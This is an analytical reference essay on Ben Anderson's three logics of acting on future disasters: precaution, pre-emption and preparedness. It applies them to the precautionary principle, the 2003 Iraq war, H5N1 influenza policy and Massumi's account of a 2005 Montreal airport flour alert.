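# Precaution, pre-emption and preparedness: three logics of acting on disasters that have not happened

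## Three ways of acting on a disaster that has not happened

Anticipatory action is anything people do now because of an event that may happen later. Governments do a lot of it. They buy vaccine against a strain of influenza that does not yet spread from person to person, put a price on carbon because of temperatures the planet may reach decades from now, and equip evacuation centres for attacks that may never happen. Newer proposals concern artificial intelligence (AI). They include pausing work on frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, capping the FLOP used to train them, and drawing up plans for an AI emergency. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total for a training run measures the model's training compute.

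People who defend measures against a disaster that has not happened cannot point to the disaster itself, so they have to justify the cost some other way. In *Preemption, precaution, preparedness* (2010), the geographer Ben Anderson distinguishes three ways of doing this, which he calls logics. Precaution halts a process before it does irreversible damage. Pre-emption starts a new process before a threat has taken shape. Preparedness readies people for the aftermath of an event without trying to prevent it.

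### How a future becomes a reason

Anderson opens with three cases. Armies devastated parts of Iraq and Afghanistan in the name of pre-empting terror. Western states had birds culled abroad for fear of avian flu. Governments set up carbon trading to limit climate change. In each case the ground for acting is something that, in a phrase Anderson takes from the philosopher Brian Massumi, "has not and may never happen". A future event becomes both the cause of an action in the present and the justification for it, which looks like a paradox. (Massumi has his own explanation, in which a threat counts as real because people feel it and act on it.)

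In these cases, Anderson finds that officials describe terrorism, abrupt climate change and epidemics that cross between species in similar terms. Each threat could irreversibly change the conditions of life, and its source is hard to identify, since terrorists blend into a population and viruses mutate wherever people and birds mix. Each disaster is also supposedly incubating already. On this view, stopping one plot or outbreak leaves in place the conditions that produced it, so anticipatory action becomes a permanent part of how liberal democracies govern.

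Anderson also distinguishes between an uncertain future, which exceeds what people know at present, and an indeterminate one, which no amount of research could make fully known. Precaution can work with uncertainty, while pre-emption starts from the assumption that the future is indeterminate.

His analysis of how people cope with such a future has three layers. The first is *styles*, or ways of talking about the future in general. He finds a style spreading in which planners treat the future as a surprise and list many possible futures, including improbable ones, rather than extrapolating from past events as an actuary would. The second is *practices*, which make a particular future vivid or exact enough to act on. Some practices use calculation. The firm Risk Management Solutions modelled roughly 2,000 possible pandemics so that insurers could estimate losses. Others use imagination, as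 when the UK's Foresight directorate produced four illustrated scenarios of the country's infrastructure after climate change. Still others use performance. In the Dark Winter exercise of June 2001, twelve former senior officials played members of the US National Security Council during a simulated smallpox release in three shopping malls. Congress later heard testimony about their horror at how unready the country was.

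The third layer is *logics*, which are coherent ways of justifying, guiding and carrying out action now on the basis of a future event. Anderson prefers the word to "doctrine" or "principle" because those suggest rules fixed in advance, whereas people rework a logic each time they use it. People can also apply several logics to the same threat at once. The practices do not determine which logic to follow. For example, a minister who has read the pandemic model still has to choose between culling poultry and buying hospital beds.

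### Precaution

Precaution means stopping or restraining a process from outside it. The process already exists and would continue without the intervention. Precaution begins only once somebody has identified a specific threat, even if the science about it is uncertain, and it has to come before the damage becomes irreversible. Between those two points, officials have to keep judging whether a response is proportionate, weighing what the threat could become against the consequences of acting and of doing nothing.

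Anderson illustrates precaution with carbon offsets. A company or country that emits too much in one place, usually in the global North, pays for a reduction somewhere else, usually in the global South, at a price set by a market. He classes offsets as precautionary because they address emissions already under way, after climate change has been identified as a threat and before it becomes irreversible. He adds that they protect a particular kind of life, one that depends on continued economic growth. Offsets don't fit the definition neatly, because they restrain emissions by creating a commodity and a global market that did not exist before, and creating something new is supposed to be the mark of pre-emption.

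The best-known formal version of this logic is the precautionary principle. *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), an analysis for the European Parliament, traces it to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "foresight principle", which emerged in the 1970s as Germany prepared laws on air pollution. The principle spread through environmental treaties and became stricter. In 1987 the ministers responsible for the North Sea declared that a precautionary approach "may require" controls on dangerous substances before there was clear evidence of a causal link. Three years later they promised action "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". The European Union wrote the principle into the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, and France added it to its constitution in 2005.

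Most discussions of precaution start from Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Irreversibility is one trigger for the principle, and "cost-effective" adds something like a proportionality requirement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also gives a stronger version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in the United States. It holds that people should take precautionary measures and that whoever proposes an activity bears the burden of proof.

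Nobody has settled on a definition. Anderson mentions more than 14. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, counts at least twenty in *Precautions & nature* and finds them incompatible with one another. Bourguignon arranges the field by strictness:

- On the minimal reading, uncertainty does not excuse inaction.
- On the median reading, uncertainty justifies action.
- On the maximal reading, authorities must regulate until someone proves that there is no hazard.

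Under the minimal reading of the precautionary principle, a regulator may act on incomplete evidence, while under the maximal reading it must keep a product restricted until the maker proves that the product causes no harm.

Sunstein does not object to the weak versions of the precautionary principle, but he argues that the strong ones are incoherent. Regulation creates risks of its own, so a rule against every uncertain risk forbids the measures it demands. The rule appears to give guidance only to people who ignore some of the risks.

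The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a related difficulty with a numerical example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. The authorities can add iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, some think the lake will recover by itself, and others think it will die whatever anyone does. A dead lake counts as −12, and the treatment's harm to land animals that drink the water counts as −5.

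| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the better option would have yielded in the same circumstances. The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case, so it favours doing nothing, whose worst case is −12, over treatment, whose worst case is −17. The minimax regret rule picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, so it favours treatment, with a maximum regret of 5, over doing nothing, with 7. Each rule has defenders who regard it as the proper form of precaution, yet the two conflict here. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would confine maximin to cases that meet four conditions: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care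 little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options carry unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. Much like Anderson's requirement of a determinate threat, the last condition prevents people from halting anything they like by imagining a bad enough result.

European practice relies more on procedure than on decision rules. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, authorities may invoke the principle only after they have identified potentially adverse effects, evaluated the available data and assessed the extent of the uncertainty. Their measures must be proportionate and consistent with earlier ones. Authorities must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measures as the science develops. They may require a producer to prove the absence of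 danger, but only case by case.

### Pre-emption

Pre-emption is the logic for threats that nobody can halt from outside because nobody can yet say what they are. Anderson takes much of his account of it from Massumi and the social theorist Melinda Cooper.

In *Pre-empting Emergence*, Cooper (2006) finds an early version in biology. In the 1950s, when public health officials expected to conquer infectious disease, the microbiologist René Dubos argued that no final victory was possible because microbes evolve in response to every cure, at times and in ways that nobody can foresee. Cooper reads Dubos as saying that people therefore have to respond to a danger long before they can locate or even recognise it. By 1992 leading microbiologists were confident that new diseases would emerge but said that it was impossible to predict where or when. The target of policy had shifted from particular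 diseases to emergence itself. Cooper argues that US defence thinking changed in a similar way after the Cold War, from a doctrine of mutual deterrence to one that included pre-emption.

Pre-emption means intervening to change the conditions from which a threat would grow. Anderson, following Massumi, calls it "incitatory" because it provokes events. His example is the war on terror. The US government said in its 2002 National Security Strategy that it would act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed", and the invasion of Iraq followed in 2003. Scholars dispute whether that war was pre-emption in this sense or an extreme form of precaution. In Anderson's view, the war's telling feature is that it set off transformative events. It incited an adversary to take form, and it moved the potential for catastrophe from the "zones of liberal peace" to the people living where the fighting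 was.

Anderson's most provocative claim is that, within the logic of pre-emption, the war's side effects, including the new security threats that critics have documented, are neither failures nor successes. If inaction is not an option, unintended effects are unavoidable, and some turn into opportunities, as when the war opened lucrative markets for private security firms. As an explanation of the war, this is hard to test, since no outcome could count against it. But it does point to a real difference between precaution and pre-emption. A regulator who bans a substance as a precaution can later learn that it is harmless and lift the ban. It is much less clear what a government could learn that would show that a pre-emptive war was unnecessary, because the threat it acted against had no definite form to begin with.

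### Preparedness

Precaution and pre-emption are both meant to stop a disaster from happening. People who practise preparedness assume that it will happen, or at least plan as if it will, and try to keep its effects from disrupting what they value.

Anderson's case is the United Kingdom after the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. British preparedness took shape after worries about the millennium computer bug, a fuel crisis and an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease in livestock, which had little in common. Planners responded with a network of central, regional and local bodies, including councils, emergency services, companies and voluntary organisations, and concentrated on capabilities useful in many kinds of emergency. For example, cities designated rest centres, emergency medical centres and evacuation points to care for anyone, whatever their legal status. Businesses acquired anonymous industrial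 units with back-up communication systems so that they could keep operating if their own premises were unusable.

Preparedness centres on resilience, the ability of a system to adapt and recover after an event. Planners can make a city resilient without knowing which event is coming, which is an advantage over precaution, since precaution requires an identified threat. But the event still happens, and somebody still suffers the initial harm. In practice, the logics also overlap. Anderson describes the British system as one for detecting, preventing and handling contingencies, but his definition of preparedness excludes prevention.

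### The logics side by side

Anderson summarizes the differences in a table, based on how people currently use each logic and meant as an aid to thinking. The version below paraphrases his.

| | Precaution | Pre-emption | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of intervention | After someone has identified the threat, while there is still time to avoid irreversible damage | Before the threat has formed and before anyone could identify it | After the event, while its effects are spreading |
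| Kind of uncertainty | One possible future, which has a name | A potential future, improbable but with a very large impact | A generic event that planners treat as if it were happening |
| Mode of action | Restraining or stopping a process from a position outside it | Entering the conditions in which a threat would form and creating something new there | Building the capability and resilience to respond |
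| Example policies | Moratoriums on new technologies, climate change mitigation, new counter-terrorism laws | Pre-emptive war, geo-engineering, creating new viruses as part of infectious disease control | Resilience, emergency planning, protection of critical infrastructure |

The last row includes two examples of pre-emption that are not military. Geo-engineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, counts as pre-emption because it would add a new process to the climate, whereas cutting emissions restrains an existing one. Virologists who make a new virus in order to study it also create something new. A moratorium on a technology, by contrast, is a clear case of precaution.

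Geo-engineering also fits the first row poorly, as Anderson concedes when he notes that it comes after the threat of climate change has emerged. Its timing matches precaution but its mode of action matches pre-emption, and he classes it as pre-emption. So when his criteria conflict, he seems to give more weight to what people do than to when they do it.

That is a reason to consider each criterion separately. Tone is also a poor guide, because de Goede and Randalls (2009), in *Precaution, Preemption*, find that calls for pre-emptive and precautionary action on terrorism and climate change resemble each other. The table gives three questions that anyone can ask about a proposal.

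1. Has anyone named a determinate threat?
2. Does the act halt a process from outside, or does it start a new one?
3. Does the act aim at the event or at its effects?

The third question is the easiest to begin with. If an act aims only at the effects of a disaster, it is preparedness, and the other answers hardly matter. If it aims at the event itself, it is precaution when the threat is named and the act halts something from outside, and pre-emption when the threat is unformed and the act starts a new process. Some cases are mixed, such as a new process started against a named threat, or a halt to some activity because of a danger that nobody has managed to specify. In these cases it is best to state which answer suggests precaution and which suggests pre-emption.

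The questions will not cover everything people do about the future, because Anderson lists more than three logics. He also mentions deterrence, in which a state discourages an enemy from attacking by threatening retaliation, and insurance, in which many people pay in advance to compensate the few who suffer a loss. Both are still in use, but the case for the other logics rests partly on the fact that these two seem to fail against catastrophe. Deterrence requires an identifiable adversary who fears retaliation, so it cannot work against a virus. On insurance, Cooper cites the historian François Ewald, who argued that catastrophic damage can exceed what any institution could compensate and can alter the conditions of life in ways that no payment restores.

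### One threat, three logics: pandemic influenza

Influenza is a useful example for these questions because governments have applied all three logics to it. H5N1 avian influenza is the strain that currently worries virologists most. European countries reported more than 2,500 detections in birds and other animals between late November 2025 and February 2026, according to figures cited by the Global Virus Network (2026), an association of virology centres. Cambodia has had more than 30 human cases since 2023, and over 40 per cent of those patients died. Virologists have not observed sustained transmission between people, so the pandemic has not happened, but a known virus is among its most likely sources.

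A government that culls infected flocks acts from outside on a named threat, before the virus adapts to people. This counts as precaution in Anderson's table, although in his opening pages he describes the culling of birds as something western states did to "prepare" for avian flu. This may be a slip, and it shows how easily the everyday sense of "prepare" can be confused with the technical sense of preparedness.

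Vaccinating the people who handle birds can follow the same logic. In 2024 the European Commission secured 665,000 doses of an H5 vaccine for poultry workers, vets and others with high exposure, enough for about 330,000 people at two doses each, according to Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Assessment* (2026). The Commission said it aimed to prevent the disease from spreading, so the target was the event itself. The first shipment was for Finland, where few of the eligible workers accepted the vaccine, which limited what this precautionary measure could prevent.

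Pre-emption can involve creating something new rather than restraining an activity. In the mid-2000s, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention experimented with genetically engineered influenza viruses to judge the pandemic potential of H5N1. Anderson has this kind of work in mind when he lists the creation of new viruses. The scientists made viruses that had not existed before to learn about a danger that nature had not yet produced. The answer to the first question, whether anyone had named a determinate threat, is yes if the threat is H5N1, but no if it is the variant that would pass easily between people, because no such variant existed. The answer can therefore depend on how narrowly someone describes the danger, and advocates on either side will be tempted to choose the description that suits them.

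Canada's March 2026 contract with the vaccine maker CSL Seqirus (2026) is a nearly pure example of preparedness. The company has agreed to make and deliver millions of doses if the World Health Organization declares an influenza pandemic. Until then the contract has no effect on the virus, birds or farms. The European purchase similarly includes an option on another 40 million doses. An H5 vaccine can therefore serve two logics. Vaccinating poultry workers this winter is meant to stop a pandemic from starting, while the optional doses are meant to limit the harm once one has started.

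An older case, the 1976 US swine flu vaccination programme, is hard to assign to just one of the three logics. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recount how doctors isolated a virus from recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, that resembled the supposed cause of the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that it had infected more than 200 soldiers. The US government began mass vaccination, but the pandemic never came, and the programme ended amid reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, in people who had received the vaccine. The threat had been identified, but mass vaccination before an outbreak both slows the spread of a virus and protects the people vaccinated, so it targets both the event and its effects. The case also supports Sunstein's point that a measure against one risk can create another.

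In *The generic biothreat, or, how we became unprepared*, Lakoff (2008) argues that over three decades American officials came to treat infectious disease as a problem of preparedness at least as much as prevention.

### Whose life, and at whose cost

Anderson warns against treating anticipation as suspect in itself, as some writing on the war on terror does. He rejects "a facile denunciation" of any action that sits between present and future, as well as the vaguer complaint that such action must reduce the openness of the future. All three logics exist to protect a life that somebody values, so a critic who condemns them wholesale would have to condemn vaccines and evacuation centres too.

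In his own, more specific test, he asks of any measure what life people mean to protect, who protects it and with what effects, and what life they abandon or destroy in the process. The answers differ within a single logic as well as between logics. Britain's rest centres, for example, were for everybody, while its back-up industrial units were for firms. Carbon offsets protect the continuity of a market. When western states had birds culled beyond their own borders, the losses fell outside the societies the cull was meant to protect.

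The test applies even where nobody objects to the measure. Avian Flu Diary estimates that covering the whole population of the European Union would take nearly 900 million doses of H5 vaccine. The option for 40 million doses would cover about 20 million people, fewer than one resident in twenty, so if the pandemic came, an official would have to decide who got vaccinated.

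## Whether the 2003 Iraq war was precaution or pre-emption

The invasion of Iraq is the clearest example of pre-emption in Anderson's account. Three years before he published it, two international relations scholars had described the same war as precaution. If the war fits both definitions equally well, there is little point in distinguishing them. Officials explained their reasons for the war at length, so their statements can be compared with each definition.

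### What officials said

President George W. Bush's administration sent its National Security Strategy to Congress in September 2002, six months before the invasion. In his introduction, Bush wrote that America's enemies had openly declared they were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that the evidence showed them doing so "with determination". He went on to write the sentence that made the document famous: "America will act against such emerging threats before they are fully formed."

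Anderson and Dictionary of War's *Pre-emption*, an essay on theories of pre-emptive power, both quote the sentence without the word "such", which makes Bush seem to promise action against any threat that might ever take shape. In the full sentence, he is talking about declared enemies who want particular weapons. In a later passage, which Dictionary of War also quotes, the administration defends anticipatory action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Here the administration takes for granted that there is an enemy and is uncertain only about when and where it will strike. That is closer to precaution, which allows for uncertainty about a threat that somebody has already named.

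Iraq was the obvious place to apply the 2002 National Security Strategy. PBS's *White House Sends National Security Strategy to Congress* (2002) linked the document to the campaign for military action against Saddam Hussein. A news report from U.S. Northern Command repeated officials' claims that Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons and already had missiles to deliver them. So the threat had a location, a leader and an alleged weapons programme, although the invaders never found the weapons.

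In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a November 2001 briefing at which intelligence officials told Vice-President Dick Cheney about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had been in contact with al-Qaeda. According to Suskind, Cheney replied that if there was a 1 per cent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty when deciding how to respond. Suskind argues that this standard later shaped policy well beyond Pakistan, including on Iraq. Cheney had a specific danger in mind and put a number on its probability, but he rejected the idea that a less probable danger should get a smaller response.

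### Why lawyers call the war preventive

In law and strategy, a state acts pre-emptively when it strikes an enemy that is about to attack, such as one whose army is massing on the border. It wages a preventive war when it attacks a weaker rival that may become dangerous, perhaps years later. Lawyers usually trace the standard for pre-emption to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, who became US secretary of state a few years later, insisted that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defence left "no moment for deliberation".

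The case for invading Iraq did not rest on evidence of an imminent Iraqi attack. Bush had said earlier in 2002 that if the country waited for threats to "fully materialize" it would "have waited too long", which amounts to an argument against requiring imminence. The Strategy acknowledged that jurists had tied pre-emption to an imminent threat, and proposed adapting the concept to new kinds of adversary. Cooper sees this as the real novelty of the doctrine. As Dictionary of War summarizes her argument, the government authorized itself to act against an emergent threat, whose occurrence nobody could locate or predict. Most lawyers and strategists would call a war on those grounds preventive rather than pre-emptive.

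*The New National Security Strategy*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, defends Bush's doctrine as ordinary self-defence, on the ground that every state may act first against imminent threats. Its next sentence quotes Bush on emerging threats, as if the same right obviously covered them. The serious argument for extending the right is that terrorists can conceal their weapons and use them without warning, so a government that waits for visible preparations may wait too long. But a government would also see no preparations if nobody were planning an attack. Once a state no longer needs evidence that an attack is near, it is hard to say what would make a threat too distant to justify a war.

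### Massumi uses the words the other way round

Massumi compares pre-emption with prevention and deterrence. On his account, people who practise prevention can investigate a threat, identify its causes and try to remove them. Stalcup, who studied American programmes for reporting suspicious activity, explains that uncertainty in prevention is a lack of knowledge, which further inquiry could reduce. She adds that removing causes is too slow once a threat is imminent. Deterrence also requires a threat that people can identify. Each side in the Cold War knew who might attack it, and kept enough weapons to make an attack suicidal.

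Pre-emption starts from what Massumi calls "objective uncertainty". According to Society and Space's *Ontopower by Brian Massumi*, a review of his 2015 book on the subject, he means that before the pre-emptive act there is no concrete threat to discover, only a background potential for threats. More intelligence work would not help, because there is nothing definite yet for analysts to find. The government gives the threat a form by acting, and aims to do so before anyone else can use the same potential. According to Stalcup, those who pre-empt bring a threat into the open so that they can manage the form it takes.

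A lawyer calls the Iraq war preventive because the attack was too remote, while Massumi calls it pre-emptive because the threat was too indefinite. In legal usage, "pre-emptive" implies better evidence of a particular attack than "preventive" does, but in Massumi's it implies worse evidence, or none. A reader who assumes the word means the same thing in both literatures will therefore understand the argument backwards.

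Massumi's scheme also does not match Anderson's exactly. It has no counterpart to preparedness, and it includes deterrence among the main logics. Its category of prevention is roughly equivalent to Anderson's precaution, but prevention requires causes that can be established, while precaution covers dangers that people have named but do not yet understand. Massumi's scheme has no obvious place for a named danger with poor evidence behind it, so such cases tend to fall under pre-emption. Much of what officials said about Iraq described a danger of this kind.

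Philipp Kender raises a different objection in the Society and Space review. He asks whether Massumi has taken the Bush administration's talk of pre-emption at face value and inflated "a mere convenient justification for state aggression" into a new form of power. This objection weakens Massumi's explanation of the war more than his classification of it. Even if officials wanted the war for other reasons, their public justification still has to belong to some logic. But a classification that relies on phrases such as "fully formed" should also account for the surrounding sentences, which name an enemy.

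In *Preemption Today*, Massumi (2025) widens the idea further. He notes that pre-emption dropped out of official US policy statements after Bush, but argues that its logic survives in drone warfare, Chinese surveillance, North American talk about safety and the conspiracy thinking of Donald Trump's supporters. He may be right about each of these, but widening the category makes it less informative to classify the Iraq war as pre-emption.

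### The case for calling it precaution

Aradau and van Munster (2007) offer the strongest rival reading in *Governing terrorism through risk*. They treat the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the indefinite detention of suspects in Britain and the targeting of Muslim communities as parts of a single way of governing, which they call precautionary risk.

Their argument begins with insurance. In France after the Revolution, compulsory insurance offered a way to deal with industrial accidents without reorganizing society. The state treated accidents as a normal part of work and compensated injured workers, who no longer had to sue their employers or take to the streets. Insurance works only if someone can estimate how often the harm will occur and money can make up for it. Terrorism makes both conditions hard to meet, because nobody can calculate the chance of the next attack and the damage may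 be irreparable.

Aradau and van Munster think the sociologist Ulrich Beck went too far when he concluded, from similar premises, that modern societies face dangers that cannot be insured against. After September 2001 an official of the US General Accounting Office told Congress that insurers had judged terrorism uninsurable "at this time". Congress then passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 as a temporary bailout, and private companies remained significant insurers against terrorism. In Aradau and van Munster's view, governments kept older methods such as insurance and the profiling of high-risk groups, and added a precautionary element that required them to avoid catastrophe whatever the sacrifice, even where they had little knowledge.

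Aradau and van Munster identify four principles in this kind of precaution: accept no risk, plan around the worst case, shift the burden of proof, and give special weight to serious and irreversible damage. All four are easy to find in the case for invading Iraq. Cheney's remark comes close to demanding zero risk. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said in September 2002 that the administration did not want the "smoking gun" to be a mushroom cloud, which is both a worst case and an irreversible one. The burden of proof fell on Iraq because the United Nations Security Council required it to account for its weapons programmes, and any gaps in its account raised suspicion. The strictest reading of the precautionary principle places a similar burden on manufacturers.

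That comparison also exposes a weakness in Aradau and van Munster's reading. They show that the war resembles precaution in its most extreme form, a doctrine of zero risk that takes no account of what a measure costs. Most governments have signed a less strict version of the principle. The Rio Declaration and the European Commission's guidelines both take account of cost, so a European food regulator who followed the zero-risk doctrine would be breaking the rules.

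De Goede and Randalls found similar appeals in debates about terrorism and climate change, and they trace part of the similarity to shared techniques, including imagination. Stockdale (2011) draws on their work in *Thinking Through Pre-emptive Security*, a conference paper he describes as a work in progress. He argues that security officials have to imagine a catastrophe because they cannot infer one from the facts. The severity of what they imagine then counts for more than its likelihood. He quotes Richard Clarke, Bush's former counter-terrorism adviser, as saying that "those with the darkest imaginations become the most powerful". Campaigners for cuts in carbon emissions also use worst cases, and Anderson himself mentions the sudden collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, so imagining catastrophe can help to justify a carbon price as well as an invasion.

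### How well Anderson's answer works

Anderson had read these critics and agrees with them that precaution and pre-emption both call for action under uncertainty, concern threats that emerge from a closely connected world, and draw force from collective apprehension. He also accepts that neither calculates risk from past events, as insurers do. He says they differ in how they intervene, since precaution halts a process and pre-emption sets off new events. In his table he therefore divides up the war on terror, placing new counter-terrorism laws under precaution and pre-emptive war under pre-emption.

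This is a good answer to de Goede and Randalls, because Anderson classes imagining a disaster as a practice, and people who share a practice can follow different logics.

Anderson's reply only partly answers Aradau and van Munster, because it is about what the war did, while they are mostly interested in the reasoning behind it. Both can be right, but Anderson's definition of pre-emption also includes a criterion about reasoning, that people act before a threat has become determinate. On Iraq, this criterion and the one about effects give different answers.

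In December 1998, American and British forces bombed Iraqi targets for four days, including sites they associated with weapons programmes. That was an attempt to set back an existing process from outside. In 2003 the same two governments, with others, removed Iraq's government, occupied the country and tried to build a new political order. The suspicion about weapons was much the same on both occasions, but the 2003 response was larger and started more new processes.

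A threat can be determinate even if it turns out not to exist, so the absence of weapons in Iraq does not show that the threat in 2003 was indeterminate. A regulator who bans a harmless chemical by mistake has still acted as a precaution against a specific danger. Anderson's reading is more plausible if the feared event was a future alliance between some hostile state and some terrorist group, with Iraq as one possible source among several. Officials described the threat both as Iraq's weapons and as such an alliance, sometimes in the same speech.

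Officials probably argued for the war largely as a precaution but carried it out as pre-emption. The distinction between the two logics works reasonably well for classifying actions and much less well for classifying arguments. It is still useful, because a sound argument for halting something may fail as a justification for starting something.

### When the act can cause the disaster

A small calculation shows where the argument fails. The model is this reference's own, and it simplifies heavily.

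Suppose that a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A government can remove the risk completely by paying a cost *C*. If it does nothing, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. Acting pays when *C* is smaller than that, which is the same as saying that

*p* > *C*/*L*.

If *C* is 1 and *L* is 1,000, the threshold is 0.1 per cent, so a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is more than enough reason to act. If *L* rises to 1 million, the threshold falls to one in a million. Someone who imagines a large enough loss can therefore justify acting on almost any probability.

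So far this is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and it is more restrained than Cheney's rule. If a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 and has a 1 per cent probability, removing the risk is worth up to 10. An official who treats the 1 per cent as a certainty will pay up to 1,000, a hundred times as much.

Now suppose that the act might itself cause a catastrophe of the same size, with probability *q*. The expected loss from acting becomes *C* + *q* × *L*, and acting pays only when

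*p* − *q* > *C*/*L*.

With *p* still at 1 per cent, *L* at 1,000 and *C* at 1, the results are as follows.

| Chance that acting causes a catastrophe (*q*) | Expected loss from doing nothing | Expected loss from acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | Act |
| 0.5% | 10 | 6 | Act |
| 0.9% | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| 2% | 10 | 21 | Do nothing |

Acting becomes the worse choice once *q* passes 0.9 per cent. When acting is more likely to cause the catastrophe than to avert it, a bigger catastrophe strengthens the case against acting. If *q* is 2 per cent, raising *L* to 10,000 gives doing nothing an expected loss of 100 and acting one of 201, so the gap in favour of doing nothing grows from 11 to 101.

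The assumption that the act removes the original risk is generous. If it removes only half of a 1 per cent risk and adds a new 0.5 per cent risk, the total chance of catastrophe is still 1 per cent, so the act does not justify any expense or loss.

In practice nobody knew *p* or *q* for Iraq, and a follower of Massumi could object that a threat without a definite form has no probability at all. But the same objection applies to the unformed consequences of a war, so the uncertainty gives no reason to prefer acting. The Strategy leaves out the risk of acting when it states that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction".

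Precautionary measures can also do harm, as the 1976 swine flu vaccinations suggest, so *q* is not always zero for precaution. But it is often small when the measure is a halt that can be lifted later. It is much harder to assume that *q* is small for pre-emption in Anderson's sense, which works by setting off new events. A branch of al-Qaeda formed in Iraq in 2004, the year after the invasion, and later became Islamic State. Its attacks were not on the scale of a nuclear explosion in an American city, but a calculation without *q* leaves out harm of this kind.

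*Precaution against Terrorism*, by Stern and Jonathan Wiener, makes the same point without algebra, arguing that officials should weigh all the risks a measure affects, including those it increases. At the time, American agencies had a procedure for reviewing precautions against health and environmental risks and improving or rejecting them. Counter-terrorism and national security policy had no equivalent, and the paper urged the government to create one.

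## A flour alert in Montreal and Massumi's account of threat as fact

In July 2004 President Bush admitted that nobody had found stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq, but said he had been right to invade anyway. Voters re-elected him four months later. If they had judged the war as a precaution against those weapons, the failure to find any should have hurt him badly. Massumi explains the result by arguing that a threat people have once felt remains a kind of fact, whatever they discover afterwards.

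He first made this argument in a conference paper, *The Future Birth of the Affective Fact* (2005), then rewrote it for a 2010 collection and again for his book *Ontopower* (2015). A Polish translation of the 2015 version, *Przyszłe narodziny afektywnego faktu*, appeared in 2019. The first and last versions both use a false alarm at Montreal's airport in spring 2005 to show how the mechanism works.

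### From white powder to affective fact

Massumi uses "affect" to mean the intensity of a body's response to something before the person has consciously registered what it is. The lag averages half a second, according to *Politics of Affect*, a review of his work. Emotion comes later, when the person has had time to name the feeling and remember it. His essay *Fear (The spectrum said)* borrows from the psychologist William James, who argued that we feel afraid because we run, and not the reverse.

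An affective fact is a threat that counts as real because people feel it and act on it, whether or not the feared thing exists. Massumi describes the Montreal incident as producing such a fact in five steps.

1. White powder spills from a suitcase. It could be anthrax, and officials raise the alarm before anyone can test it.
2. The alarm triggers fear. Nobody knows what the powder is, but the fear already has a definite character, because people are nervous about poison in particular.
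3. Officials do everything they would do if the powder were anthrax. They close the airport and the motorway leading to it, send in crews in white protective suits and keep frightened passengers in the terminal while a news helicopter circles.
4. Transport and trade suffer much as they would after an attack, and airports with flights bound for Montreal feel the effects too.
5. A laboratory identifies the powder as flour. The press goes on calling the incident a "toxic substance alert", and Massumi never sees anyone call it a flour alert.

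Massumi summarizes the mechanism this way: "Threat triggers fear. The fear is of disruption. The fear is a disruption." He concludes that "Preemption does not prevent, it effects", meaning that it brings about what it was supposed to stop. He compares an alarm to smoke, which is ordinarily a sign of a fire that has already started. Economists read their indicators as smoke from fires still to come, but he argues that an alarm goes further and starts the fire.

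The last step makes the threat a fact. The official name of the incident refers to what people feared, and it doesn't change after the laboratory result. After enough repetitions, Massumi argues, people can easily conclude that there really was anthrax at the airport. Nobody complains about the closure. People have seen the authorities take control, so the false alarm leaves them more confident in the security system, and news reports present it as having made passengers safer.

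The second of Massumi's three sentences is the weak one. A traveller who sees white powder is afraid of dying, and closing an airport does not kill anyone. The closure did cause disruption, which an airport manager or a finance minister fears, but that fear did not set off the alarm.

The sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy helps to separate the two. In his example from 1948, depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is failing. They all withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail and the rumour true. Massumi calls the process an "affectively self-fulfilling" prophecy, but in Montreal the suspicion of anthrax never became true, and only its costs were real.

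### What a reporter saw

AviationPros' *Four People Treated After Unknown Substance Leaks at Montreal Airport* (2005), a Canadian Press story dated 4 May, probably describes the same incident, since the airport, the time and the white powder match. On a Tuesday evening, a customs employee opened a package from London about the size of a ring box, saw powder and felt ill. Four of the eleven people in the customs area complained of a nauseating smell, sore throats, headaches and difficulty breathing. Firefighters in gas masks hosed them down outdoors, behind plastic sheets, on a cold night. One man with a heart condition went to hospital, and an ambulance spokesman suggested that stress may have played a part.

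Police sealed off the immediate area, and the rest of the airport kept working. No flights were delayed or cancelled. If this is the incident Massumi describes, the large-scale disruption his argument depends on did not happen.

The report supports Massumi on a smaller scale. Four people had physical symptoms, and it is hard to see how flour could have caused all of them. This is close to his claim that fear has effects of its own. But flour does not normally have a nauseating smell, so the package may have contained something else, or there may have been two incidents.

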